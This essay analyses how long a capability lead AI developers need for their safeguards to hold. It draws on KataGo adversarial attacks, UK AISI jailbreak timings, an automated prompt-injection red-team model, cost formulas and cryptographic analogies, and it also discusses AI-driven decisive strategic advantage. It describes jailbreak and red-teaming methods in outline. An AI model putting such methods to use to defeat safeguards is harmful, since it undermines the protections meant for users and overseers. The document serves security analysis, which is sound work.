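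Counting random questions probably overstates how hard attacks are to find, because attackers learn from their failures. Christiano writes that such a count cannot be the right definition. Somebody placing stones at random would almost never build a ring that the Go program KataGo misjudged. Wang's team started with an attacker that knew nothing about Go, and it learned to build such rings by practising against early, weak versions of KataGo and then stronger ones.

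Even if the scheme worked, it would remove only the weaknesses that a model inherits from its overseers. Training introduces others, and some models may be unable to represent a fully secure policy. KataGo's trouble with rings came from training, since it learned by playing against itself and had no overseer to inherit the weakness from. The scheme also requires an overseer who is already fairly secure, and it doesn't protect the overseer from the model being trained. Some arguments might get through every round, because the overseers would find them convincing, then find their own reasons for accepting them convincing, and so on. Christiano wasn't sure whether such an argument should count as an attack.

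Well-behaved copies can also behave badly as a group. One copy might work out what the user wants and another how best to achieve it, and together they could pursue a goal in a way nobody intended. The group is less capable too. Translators who never see a whole sentence translate worse, and after enough rounds the group may know no French and have to rely on a dictionary.

Christiano spent part of a summer trying the splitting procedure in a programming project, and became more optimistic that it could make people's judgments more secure. He later added a note to his 2016 post saying that the procedure clearly couldn't work on its own, although he still found the basic approach plausible. Interest seems to have faded since then. One reader who searched the LessWrong forum found a single passing mention of the idea in three years. Another replied that the procedure sounded like building a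 bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and that such a bureaucracy wouldn't necessarily behave well. Developers have instead put their effort into adversarial training, which Dai had criticised.

### Repairing a Go program

Being more capable than one's attackers is not enough to be safe from them. The Go program KataGo was vulnerable to a program that loses to amateurs, even though Go should be an easy case for adversarial training. KataGo is far stronger than its attackers, they can only place stones or pass, and the rules settle who has won, so Dai's worry about the judge doesn't apply.

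KataGo plays better when it examines more positions before each move, but doing so only partly protected it from attack. Wang and colleagues found that their attacker's win rate fell from 97% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move to 82% at a million and 72% at ten million, which takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. The Go expert on the team could also beat a top-ranked KataGo bot after giving it nine free stones, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

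Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses. The first was the ring positions that KataGo's developers had added to its training. The second was the nine rounds of attack and repair, in which KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker. The third was a new program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's usual kind caused the weakness. The new program reached roughly the level of top human players. The researchers then trained new attackers against each version.

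| Defended program | How the attacker won | Positions examined per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | lured it into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ring, last attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
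| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

After the nine rounds of repairs, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to attackers it had already faced. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. But the repairs didn't generalize. Most of the new attackers built rings that differed slightly in shape or contents, which a human would handle as easily as the old ones, and KataGo kept losing to them. In the toy calculation's terms, KataGo behaved as if it had so many flaws that fixing even 99.9% of them would leave plenty for the next attacker. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is that KataGo trains only against itself, because a player who never meets an unfamiliar opponent has little reason to explore.

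The 4% result is more hopeful. The attacker behind it won 81% of games at the moderate setting of 512 positions per move, but stopped improving at a much lower level when KataGo examined 4,096. The last attacker of the nine rounds did much better, but training it took far more computation, about 26% of what the defended program had used. Adversarial training and a longer look-ahead therefore increase the computation an attack requires. That may be enough for a developer if the outsiders it faces don't have that much computing power. Christiano's standard is higher, because it would require KataGo to withstand an attacker with as much computing power as its developer. KataGo fell short of that by at least a factor of four.

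These attackers also had the advantage of practising on a system that did not change, which a developer can sometimes prevent. The developer of an online service can watch for somebody practising an attack and change the system before they finish. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences of this kind.

### How long experts take to break AI models

The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts posed as attackers and looked for a universal jailbreak that would get each system to answer questions about biological weapons. The earlier system took them 10 minutes, because an already public jailbreak worked on it. The later one took over 7 hours, about 40 times as much effort, and required a new jailbreak. They have found universal jailbreaks for every system they have tested, and the answers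 they extract are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

A factor of 40 in six months is a real improvement, but 7 hours is still less than a day's work for one expert. The figure also comes from only two systems and one topic, which is among the most heavily defended, and part of the gain may come from fixing a weakness that everybody knew about.

Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reports in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to break a model varies widely. One model took about 5 hours on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful topics. Some developers' latest models took around 30 minutes, and others' took around 5 hours. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Davies calls expert time a rough measure, and says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks every time the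 defenders made progress. The defences may therefore have improved by more than the hours suggest, since the later system faced better attackers. The system that took 7 hours would also probably take the team less time now.

Capability alone doesn't seem to help a model resist attacks much. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a test of difficult science questions with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition. It found an R² of 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Davies attributes improvements in robustness mainly to deliberate investment, for example in separate classifiers. This is evidence against the idea that a system can withstand attackers just by being as capable as they are.

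Training can make models harder to attack. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes experiments in which an attacking model and a defending model trained together. In one case, the success rate of an attack that adapts to its target fell from 45% to 7%. The success rate of an attack that requires the model's weights fell from 62% to 25%, so the training helped proportionally less against the attacker with more access.

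OpenAI has since tried something similar on a far larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that trained against a varied group of defending models, which were all learning at the same time. The attacker was rewarded for making the defenders fail, mostly through prompt injection, and the defenders were rewarded for resisting while still completing their tasks. Both sides began as strong reasoning models, so this comes close to a contest between equals. The run used as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning (reward-based training) runs.

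The finished attacker found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. It also succeeded more often than human red-teamers in public competition scenarios unlike those it had trained on. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against this attacker, and as of July 2026 GPT-5.6 was the company's most robust model against prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues nonetheless write that robustness "remains far from solved". They also confirm that, for the same number of tries, an attacker that could use feedback to revise its attempts succeeded more often than one that made unrelated attempts.

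OpenAI had used weaker versions of this attacker to train each of its main models since GPT-5.2, and the next attacker still beat those models. This resembles what happened with KataGo, although GPT-5.6 may resist attacks for longer. An outsider who could afford a similar run might well find new weaknesses in GPT-5.6, particularly if they trained their attacker differently. Few outsiders can afford such a run today, so OpenAI's advantage in computing power probably protects GPT-5.6 at least as much as its training does.

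### Needing no lead, or only equal means

Some researchers think developers shouldn't rely on anybody's weakness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants developers to ask what an AI would do if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky (2016) counts it as a bug if the AI would do harm, even if nobody expects it to become that powerful. He argues that if NASA found that a rocket's engines would explode whenever four planets lined up, it would fix the code even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years.

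Yudkowsky's test concerns the AI's own power, but one could also ask whether the system would still be safe if outsiders knew every one of its flaws. If it would, the developer would need no capability lead over them. His examples suggest what this would require. He would rather have an AI pause itself and wait for approval when it gains a new ability than depend on programmers to press a pause button in time. He also prefers a list of permitted kinds of plan to a list of forbidden ones, because the AI then leaves strange new options alone until somebody approves them. Some defences against prompt injection already follow a similar principle. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark whose attacker adapts to each defence, the most robust systems restricted which sources an AI agent could use for the details of its actions, and didn't depend on spotting malicious text.

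This approach is easier for some systems than for others. A developer can probably list everything a travel-booking assistant is allowed to do, but not everything an AI researcher might usefully try. No system could pass the test against omnipotent outsiders, since they could replace the system with one of their own. The test is more useful for finding out which assumptions about outsiders a safety argument depends on. Yudkowsky accepts guesses about what an AI cannot do as a second line of defence, and a developer could treat its lead over outsiders the same way.

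Christiano has also argued for the other extreme, where equal means are roughly enough. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) supposes that whatever an unaligned AI could do to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could do something analogous and gain about as much influence. If this is true, people who have most of the world's resources can keep most of the influence without being far ahead of everybody else. The name comes from game theory. In a game where an extra move can never hurt, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy.

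Christiano offered this as a premise for other arguments, and he and Dai discussed several exceptions. Equal influence may be worth little if it comes too late to affect the decisions that matter. People may be unable to copy a strategy that they don't understand, and an AI that defers to its users' mistakes will lose influence to one that doesn't. An unaligned AI may also care more about the distant future than people do, and save resources that people would spend. Christiano was particularly worried that people would hand resources over to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

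Even without these exceptions, the assumption wouldn't make any particular system safe. Before release, a developer can run the same search for flaws as an attacker, but the attacker has the advantage of going last. It sees the finished system and needs to find only one flaw. Moving first never hurts in the game-theory argument, but releasing a model gives every attacker something to practise on. A developer with the same resources as its attackers could therefore keep its share of influence in the world even as attackers broke one of its systems after another.

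The remaining option is to avoid having stronger adversaries. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that anyone who patches a flaw and then relaxes is implicitly betting that nobody much more capable is looking for similar flaws. Better monitoring may not help, just as watching one cell block may only lead prisoners to dig their tunnel in another. One commenter agreed that security against much stronger adversaries is very difficult, and thought it better to aim for a world without them. Developers could agree not to build such systems, people's own abilities could grow along with AI's, or each generation of AI could help to design a slightly more capable one safely. The commenter assumed that AI would improve gradually, and expected to be much less optimistic if it improved in a sudden jump. If an outsider made such a jump first, developers would face the kind of adversary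 they had hoped to avoid.

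## How can the required lead be calculated?

Developers rarely say how long a lead their safety arguments need, but a rough figure can be calculated from estimates of a system's margin, its holding time and the speed of AI progress. The formula below is an original illustration, not an established method. Its inputs are uncertain, but it shows how they trade off against each other.

### A formula for the required lead

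Suppose that the frontier rises by *g* points a year on a capability index, and that outsiders follow the same path *L* years behind. A developer deploys a system with margin *m*, so the strongest attacker it withstands is *m* points above the frontier on that day. After *t* years, outsiders will be *g*(*t* − *L*) points above where the frontier stood at deployment. The system is safe as long as that is no more than its margin:

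*g*(*t* − *L*) ≤ *m*

If the system must hold for *H* years, this has to be true when *t* = *H*. Rearranging gives the required lead:

*L* ≥ *H* − *m*/*g*

The last term, *m*/*g*, is the time the frontier takes to rise by the margin. A positive margin shortens the required lead by that amount, and a negative margin lengthens it.

The trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index is a convenient choice for *g*. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, 7 points correspond to six months of progress.

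| Margin | Lead required to hold for 12 months | How long the system holds if outsiders trail by 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| +7 points | 6 months | 12 months |
| 0 | 12 months | 6 months |
| −7 points | 18 months | 0 months |

The last row describes a system whose protection runs out on the day it is deployed. Negative margins seem to be common, since the UK AI Security Institute's experts have got past the safeguards of every system they have tested. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the index with a score of 162. If a system deployed that month had a margin of −7, the strongest attacker it could withstand would be about as capable as GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 155 and was then six months old.

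A developer could roughly estimate a margin by having a series of older models attack the system and noting the first one that succeeds. The estimate would be too generous if the attackers that matter are much better at attacking than one would expect from their general scores, as the program that beat KataGo was.

The holding time is usually the easiest of these numbers to change. A developer who replaces each system after three months instead of twelve needs nine months less lead, whatever the margin. But with a margin of −7, the required lead never falls below six months, however often the developer replaces the system, because attackers at the level the frontier reached six months earlier can already break each replacement. Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, so its holding time has no end, and no finite lead is enough unless society becomes able to prevent the harm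 in some other way.

### When money is the attacker's limit

Some attacks are already possible for anyone who can pay for them, and for these it makes more sense to ask when outsiders will be able to afford one. Let *C* be the cost of the attack today and *B* the attacker's budget, and suppose the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years the attack costs *C*/*r*ᵗ. The attacker can afford it once that equals *B*, which happens after:

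*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*r*)

Suppose an attack costs $3 million and a novice attacker has $30,000, so *C*/*B* is 100. If costs fall threefold a year, the novice has to wait about 4.2 years. The wait is 2 years if costs fall tenfold a year, and 1.25 years if they fall fortyfold. A state agency with a large enough budget could pay for the attack today.

The right value of *r* is uncertain and surely differs between attacks. The UK AI Security Institute found a 45-fold price gap between two comparable models released five months apart, which suggests that *r* can be very high, though this is only one comparison. Attackers' budgets can also grow. If costs fall tenfold a year while budgets double, the novice waits about a year and a half instead of two years.

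If the cost of an attack falls by a factor of *r* each year, making it ten times as expensive delays it by the same amount of time whatever it cost originally. The delay is about two years at *r* = 3 and seven and a half months at *r* = 40. The same institute's experts needed about 40 times as long to break the later of two AI systems as the earlier one. That improvement adds more than three years of delay if the cost of such work falls threefold a year, but only one year if AI takes over the work and the cost falls fortyfold a year.

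### How cryptographers choose key lengths

For decades, cryptographers have calculated how large a security margin a system needs from how long it must stay secure. An attacker who knows no better way to read an encrypted message has to try every possible key, and each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possibilities. In 2001, Lenstra and Verheul's *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* recommended key lengths intended to give adequate security for the next 20 to 30 years, based on explicit assumptions that readers could change. Giry and Bulens (2020), in *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*, turned the equations into an online calculator. A user enters the year until which a system needs protection, and the calculator returns the shortest suitable key length.

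The history of one cipher shows how much more slowly the attackers' costs fell. The Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1977, has 56-bit keys. Lenstra and Verheul list a 1980 design for a $50 million machine that would have found a key in two days, and a 1993 design for a $1 million machine that would have taken 3.5 hours. In 1998 somebody built a machine for $130,000 that took 112 hours. Measured as price multiplied by search time, the cost fell by a factor of about 1.65 a year between the two designs, or about 1.3 a year between the 1980 design and the real machine. At those rates, an attacker with a hundredth of the necessary budget would have had to wait between 9 and 16 years to afford the search.

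Cryptographers can also add margin with very little effort. Even if the cost of an attack falls 1.65-fold a year, seven or eight more bits give another decade of protection. A table by Giry (2020) lists minimums of 112 bits from NIST and 128 from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, for the period up to 2030. The 16-bit difference means 65,536 times as much work for an attacker. A cautious user can choose the longer key. AI developers have no comparable way to add margin, as KataGo's nine rounds of repair showed.

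Lenstra and Verheul deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, usually underestimating the effort an attack would take so that keys would look weaker than they were. Nobody had publicly broken a 512-bit key for RSA, a widely used cipher, until 1999, but they refused to conclude from this that a 1,024-bit key must be safe for a long time. They thought it safe to assume that unpublished attacks were "many years ahead" of published ones. If AI developers assumed that secret attack tools were even one year ahead of those they knew about, they could no longer count on a six-month lead.

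Pessimism about computing costs doesn't protect against a completely new method of attack, and Lenstra and Verheul acknowledge that "a single bright idea" could defeat their recommendations. A new method suddenly broke one popular family of ciphers in the 1980s. Lenstra and Verheul also say that nearly all the failures they have seen came from badly designed protocols or weak passwords, not short keys. Some networks accepted 14-character passwords but encrypted them in two halves, so an attacker only had to break seven characters at a time. The formula should likewise use the margin of the weakest channel, because a mediocre attacker who bribes an engineer may defeat a system that withstands very capable attackers using ordinary accounts.

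### Repeated attempts, jumps and hidden models

The formula models a single attacker who either can or cannot break the system, but real systems face many attackers who can keep trying. For cryptographic keys this makes little difference. Lenstra and Verheul calculate that if a billion people each guessed once at a 50-bit key, the chance that any of them got it right would be one in a million. AI safeguards are much weaker than such keys. An attack that works half the time in ten tries would work 99.9% of the time in a hundred, if the tries were independent. If a thousand people each have a 0.1% chance of breaking a system this year, the chance that at least one of them does is 63%.

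A margin therefore means little unless we know how many attempts the adversary gets. The same system might have a margin of +7 against somebody who gets ten tries and −7 against somebody who gets ten thousand. Banning accounts and limiting queries reduce the number of attempts, so they can increase the margin even if the model is no more robust.

Sudden jumps in capability are another problem. If outsiders unexpectedly gain 7 points, the system loses six months of protection at once. When a jump happens at the frontier first, a developer with a six-month lead has about six months to study the new capability before outsiders have it, but a jump by outsiders comes without warning. Anthropic's August 2026 risk assessment lists the possibility that relevant capabilities will change suddenly with scale as one of its limitations.

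Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* (2026) argues that Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was close to the existing trend, although it looked to many people like such a jump. Mythos discovered unknown security flaws in every major web browser and operating system, according to Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026), and Anthropic at first released it only to selected organisations so that they could help fix the flaws. In early 2025, researchers had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year. The leading models of early 2026 scored around 80%, and Mythos scored 93%.

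This is decent evidence that software engineering skill improved steadily, but attackers' abilities could still have jumped. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* explains that Mythos might find five flaws in one piece of software and chain them into a single attack. A model that gets each of five steps right half the time completes the whole chain only 3% of the time, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time completes it 59% of the time. Gradual improvement at each step can therefore make an attack practical fairly suddenly.

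Hidden models complicate the measurement of leads. *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company held Mythos back for four months. If a hidden model is four months ahead, the developer's lead over outsiders is four months longer than it appears. But the true frontier is also about 4.7 points higher, which lowers the margin of whatever the developer has deployed by 4.7 points and lengthens the required lead by four months. The two effects cancel out if the developer measures both from the same frontier.

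A rival's unreleased models shorten a developer's lead. Suppose a rival's releases trail the frontier by six months, but it uses each model privately for four months before releasing it. That rival is only two months behind, so a developer who looked only at release dates would overestimate its own lead by a factor of three.

### When both sides invest more

The formula also treats the margin as fixed at deployment, but both the developer and its attackers may keep investing. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, study what happens as both sides' investments grow. They define *F*(*A*, *D*) as the success an attacker can expect after investing *A* against a defender who has invested *D*. For a chosen level of success, they divide *D* by the smallest *A* that achieves it. A higher ratio means an easier attack.

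In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that use undiscovered software flaws, growth in investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later. When both sides have invested little, more spending makes the attacker better at finding the many places that the defender hasn't covered. Once the defender has covered nearly everything, there is little left to find. In their example, a wall that covers a whole border is much more than twice as useful as one that covers half, because an attacker can walk around half a wall.

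The same thing happens in the earlier toy example of a system with ten serious flaws, if the developer and the attacker stay equally good at finding them.

| Chance that each side finds any given flaw | Chance that the attacker finds at least one flaw the developer missed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

The same advance in AI could increase or reduce the required lead, depending on how thoroughly the developer has already searched. If better AI tools take both sides from 10% to 50%, the developer becomes less safe even though it has kept up with its attackers. If the tools take both sides from 90% to 99%, the developer becomes much safer without having gained any lead.

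Garfinkel and Dafoe don't expect every contest to follow this pattern, and think missile defence probably doesn't. The pattern also requires that the defender can find and fix nearly all the flaws. That seems plausible for well-maintained software, but KataGo kept losing to slight variations on attacks it had already learned to handle. If large neural networks are like KataGo, extra investment may favour the attacker for a long time.

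### Does faster progress make a short lead enough?

If AI progress speeds up, a six-month lead will represent a larger gap in capability. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, used this idea to argue that a short lead might let one AI project dominate the world. He supposed that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that a great power 30 years ahead of everybody else in the industrial era could have conquered them. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. With progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough.

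Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. Kokotajlo thought a company could keep one for several years by hoarding its discoveries while still using others' published research. He expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because they depend on people and institutions that would change little. Given this kind of AI development, he put the chance that a single project could gain such an advantage at 30% or more.

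In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021; DSA means decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo says a key part of his earlier argument was wrong because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has 100 secret ideas. If its rivals discover 100 ideas a year, it is one year ahead of them. If they speed up to 1,000 a year, the same 100 ideas put it only about five weeks ahead.

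Kokotajlo compared two such projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. If both projects rely entirely on their own discoveries, the distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them then grows slightly, while the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo concluded that a project that contributed only a small part of overall progress would struggle to keep a three-year lead. He thought this would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

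Kokotajlo still believed that a short lead would be enough for dominance if a project could keep it, and that a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a multi-year acceleration probably could keep one. One commenter suggested that hoarding would get easier if research sped up more than spying did. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but didn't know whether it would help enough. He also quoted Christiano, who found it plausible that a major world power could pull far enough ahead to "win a war handily", but not that a smaller entity such as a company could.

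A larger gap in capability is much less useful for a safety argument than for dominance. Outsiders can break a deployed system once they reach the level at which it fails, even if they are still behind the frontier, and that level doesn't rise as the frontier advances. The table gives the lead required for a system to resist outsiders for 12 months at different speeds of progress.

| Frontier progress per year | Required lead with a margin of +7 | Required lead with a margin of −7 |
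|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 6 months | 18 months |
| 28 points | 9 months | 15 months |
| 140 points | 11.4 months | 12.6 months |

As *g* rises, *m*/*g* approaches zero, so the required lead approaches the holding time. For developers with positive margins, the required lead rises because outsiders get through the margin sooner. For developers with negative margins, it falls, but never below the holding time.

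The available lead may also shrink, for the reason Kokotajlo identified. Suppose outsiders stay 7 points behind the frontier instead of six months behind. At 14 points a year, a system with a margin of +7 holds for exactly 12 months. If progress doubles to 28 points a year, outsiders trail by only three months, while the required lead rises to nine months. The system then fails after six months.

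Replacing the system twice as often, every six months, would solve this problem because the required lead would fall to three months, which the developer has. Faster progress is harmless in this example as long as holding times shrink in proportion. A company that runs its model as an online service might be able to shorten them that much, particularly if AI does much of the testing. A hospital that takes a year to approve new software would find it much harder.

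### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Researchers disagree about whether AI has begun to speed up AI research, and the published measurements are inconclusive. If AI has begun to do so, *g* could keep rising, and a developer who used last year's trend would overestimate how long a positive margin lasts.

Progress on the index did accelerate in 2024. Epoch AI puts it at 6 points a year for models without reasoning and 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived. But one new training method could explain that change, even if AI did none of the research. If AI were increasingly speeding up its own development, progress should have accelerated again since then, and as of August 2026 it had not. The highest score was still Claude Fable 5's 162.5 from June, while the trend line had reached 164.5. That gap is well within the normal scatter, so it isn't evidence of a slowdown either.

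The straight line doesn't prove that AI isn't helping, for two reasons. Progress may be getting harder, in which case researchers would need more and more help from AI just to keep the same pace. A speed-up would also probably appear first in models that companies keep for themselves, which the index doesn't include.

AI's hacking capabilities are apparently improving faster than before. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the policy research institute IAPS, cites a UK government assessment that they are doubling every four months, where they previously doubled every eight. At the old rate, a six-month lead meant being about 1.7 times as capable as outsiders, and at the new rate it means about 2.8 times. The change could reflect heavy investment in coding skills, so it doesn't necessarily mean that AI is improving itself. Still, a developer worried about hackers should use the rate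 for hacking in the formula, not the rate for AI in general.

Even if progress doesn't accelerate, forecasts are imprecise compared with the leads in question. Epoch AI's trend gives a score of about 170 for a new frontier model at the start of 2027, with a 90% prediction interval from 166 to 176. That range spans about 10 points, or nearly nine months of progress at the current rate of 14 points a year. A developer with a six-month lead would be unwise to plan on exactly that rate.

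### Clinton's estimate for Mythos-class hacking

One estimate to put into the formula comes from Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. Here the system is the world's software, and the attackers are people using open-weight models that hack as well as Mythos. Converge Digest's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Clinton told a conference on June 24, 2026, that such models could arrive within 7 to 10 months, or between late January and late April 2027.

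The article also reports Anthropic's estimate that open-weight models currently trail by 7 to 10 months in advanced hacking, which is a slightly different claim. Anthropic had announced Mythos more than two months earlier, so if open-weight models match it on Clinton's schedule, they will have taken about 9 to 13 months.

Other experts gave quite different figures. In April, Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor told Platformer that open-weight models would need about six months. Washington Technology's *World needs to 'get ready' for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, expected other companies to have similar models within a few months and Chinese open-weight models to follow "a year to a year and a half later". Semafor, which hosted the event where Clark spoke, reported his estimate as within a year and a half. The estimates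 range from October 2026 to about the beginning of 2028.

Clinton reportedly also expected about 18 hard months after the open-weight models arrive, but neither Converge Digest's article nor his own summary of the talk includes this figure. In that summary, Clinton (2026) predicts that software will stop shipping with security bugs in 2 to 5 years, because every company will have a Mythos-class model check its code before release. He calls this the "permanent defender advantage". This prediction resembles the second half of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern, in which defenders eventually cover nearly everything. The hard months would be the first half.

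The 7 to 10 months are an available lead. The 2 to 5 years are closer to a holding time, since the world has to get by with insecure software for that long. The margin is probably negative, because Mythos found serious flaws in all the major browsers and operating systems. Even if the margin were zero, the required lead would equal the holding time of 24 to 60 months, leaving a shortfall of 14 to 53 months. The reported 18 months are near the bottom of this range and would imply that defenders need 25 to 28 months in total.

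Clinton's 7 to 10 months shouldn't be treated as a required lead, because a lead of that length would make the world safe only if defenders could fix their software in that time. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* observes that Mythos and other new models have greatly sped up the discovery of flaws but haven't sped up repairs as much. Faster discovery may even make things worse for a while, if organisations learn about flaws that attackers can also find and then take months to fix them.

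It would also assume that the dangerous attackers are waiting for open-weight models. A state or rival company with its own closed model doesn't have to wait, and a criminal may be able to do enough damage with a model weaker than Mythos. Aspen Digital adds that open-weight models are catching up with closed ones, helped by the software built around them, so an attacker with good supporting tools might be ready before the model itself has caught up.

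Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* questions whether the arrival of such open-weight models would be a disaster. It argues that the alarm over Mythos lumps together too many unknowns, and that similar alarms over GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 faded. It is right that knowing when open-weight models will catch up doesn't tell us how much harm will follow, since that also depends on how much software is still vulnerable by then. The earlier alarms are weaker evidence, because neither of those models had found flaws in every major browser.

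Clinton's forecast depends on Anthropic keeping Mythos's weights secret. If they leak, he writes, "the advantage inverts overnight", and defenders would still need years to fix their software.

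## How far behind the leading AI developers are outside actors now?

Open-weight models trail the public frontier by roughly three to seven months on most published measures, and the closest rival laboratories trail it by weeks. Nobody has published a comparable figure for hostile states.

The lead in hacking was shorter than Anthropic expected. Clinton's June 2026 forecast implied that open-weight models would take 9 to 13 months to match Mythos. On September 29, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the company's researchers wrote that such models "have now arrived". *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) by itself. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that, starting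 from known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. It also reports that on 100 tasks that involved hijacking open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%.

### The gap in general capability

Epoch AI first estimated the gap on its Capabilities Index in October 2025, using models released since January 2023. On average, the best open-weight score was 3.5 months behind the best closed score, though Epoch's headline figure was three. The estimate is loose, since its 90% interval runs from about one month to just over five. Individual gaps varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model for about seven weeks in 2024.

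Epoch AI's later figure of four months, or 8 index points, covers January to May 2026. It isn't evidence that the gap is growing, because four months is well inside the earlier interval.

The newer estimate's two figures, 8 points and four months, seem to disagree, since 8 points at 14 points a year is about seven months of progress. Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI decides that an open-weight model has caught up. Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random resamples of the test results. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations.

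Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, shows how much this can matter. Judged by its score of 148.2, it was nearly six months behind GPT-5. But the two models' margins of error overlap heavily, so under Epoch AI's rule they probably count as level, and the lag is measured only from the release of a clearly better closed model. If that model was Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November 2025 and scored 153.5, Kimi K2.5 was only a little over two months behind.

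When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the average gap rose from four months to six. The remaining one-month difference is within the margin of error, since the 90% interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, or 6 to 9 months at the trend rate. Six months is the best guess for a developer's lead. Four months is more cautious because it assumes outsiders are closer behind.

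A newer comparison, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), gives a shorter lag. It counts the days since a closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on an index from Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3 because no better open-weight model had appeared in the meantime. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 95 days and DeepSeek-R1 130 days. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out in December.

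The lag is shortest on the day of a release, when attackers get the new capability, and then grows by a day every day until the next release. A developer should therefore plan around the lag at release rather than the average over time, which is longer.

### The gap in hacking skill

AISI's July 2026 estimate of 4 to 7 months combines two kinds of test. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as web security, cryptography and finding flaws in programs. The easiest 18 are for people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 usually require at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it.

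The upper figure comes from The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks. It also couldn't tell whether models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they couldn't sustain a long plan.

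AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking had narrowed. AISI may also have slightly underrated open-weight models, because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

GLM-5.2's price advantage was much smaller than DeepSeek V4-Pro's. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. A full-length attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

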